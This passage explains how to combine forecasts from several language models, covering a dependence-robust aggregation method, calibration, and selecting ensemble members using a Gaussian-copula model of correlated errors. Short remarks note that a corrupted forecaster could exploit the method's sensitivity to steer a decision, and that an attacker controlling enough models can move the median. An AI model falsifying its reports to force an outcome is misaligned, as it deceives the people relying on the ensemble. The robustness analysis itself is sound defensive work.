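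The method needs a long record of forecasts drawn from an unchanging distribution, because later forecasts can reverse the meaning of earlier ones. Suppose both forecasters say 1/2 for the first third of the period, then take turns saying 0 while the other says 1/2. The event must then have happened on every early day. If they take turns saying 1 instead of 0, it can't have happened on any early day, and nobody could tell these cases apart during the first third. The number of possible combinations of forecasts also grows quickly, and five agents that answer in steps of 5% can produce about four million.

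Calibration is the harder requirement for language models. On evenly split questions, a calibrated forecaster has an expected Brier score of at most 0.25. All 15 of Douven's models scored worse than 0.25 on his initial questions, where the outcomes split almost evenly. A builder could calibrate the models first, but that requires questions with known answers, which the method was meant to avoid.

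"Robust" in the paper's title means robust to unknown dependence between honest forecasters. The method does not protect against a corrupted forecaster and can magnify the effect of a false report. If forecaster 1 reports 1/3 instead of 2/3 on a day in the last third, the mean falls from 1/2 to 1/3, but the implied chance of rain falls from 2/3 to 0. A forecaster that wants a particular decision can exploit this sensitivity.

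### Choosing members with a model of their errors

A builder can also use past errors to decide which models to include. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) describes errors on true/false questions with a *Gaussian copula*. Each model has a hidden, normally distributed score on every question and answers wrongly when the score falls below a threshold set by its accuracy. The scores are correlated across models, so the models tend to get the same questions wrong.

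If all the models have accuracy α and every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited ensemble approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. Models that are 80% accurate with a correlation of 0.55 would still be wrong together on 12.8% of questions. At a correlation of 0.8 the floor is 17.3%, not much better than one model's 20%. The formula holds for the best possible way of combining the answers, so a better rule can't lower the floor. Choosing less correlated models can.

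Their selection method starts with the model whose answers are most informative about the truth, then repeatedly adds the model whose answers add the most information to those already chosen. In one test, they turned 4,183 medical exam questions into 8,366 true/false questions and used 80% of them to estimate the error patterns of 12 models. The method chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Choosing by accuracy alone would have picked four OpenAI models first, whose scores correlated at about 0.7 to 0.8 with one another, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 between families. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear family effect on Fermi questions.

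Five members chosen this way were wrong on 16.3% of the test questions, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on 16.9% in the one run for which Turkmen and colleagues list accuracies, so the four extra models reduced the error only slightly. Avoiding similar answers without enough regard for accuracy worked worse, with error levelling off at about 17.3%, because it added models that were right only 66% to 67% of the time.

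The method combines the answers by looking up how often each pattern of answers went with "true" in the solved questions. This gives no protection against a corrupted agent, since changing one answer moves the lookup to a different table entry, which may hold any value. Five models have 32 possible patterns, but twelve have 4,096, with only about 6,700 questions to estimate them from. The full set of twelve did worse than smaller ensembles.

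A builder can also use the selection without the lookup, by choosing the members from past errors and taking the ordinary median of their reports. The median's guarantees then apply to the chosen members, as long as their selection does not depend on the current reports. The builder loses some of the benefit, because the median often gives no weight to a model chosen for being different. A smaller ensemble is also easier to capture, since an attacker must control six of twelve models to move the median without limit, but only three of five.
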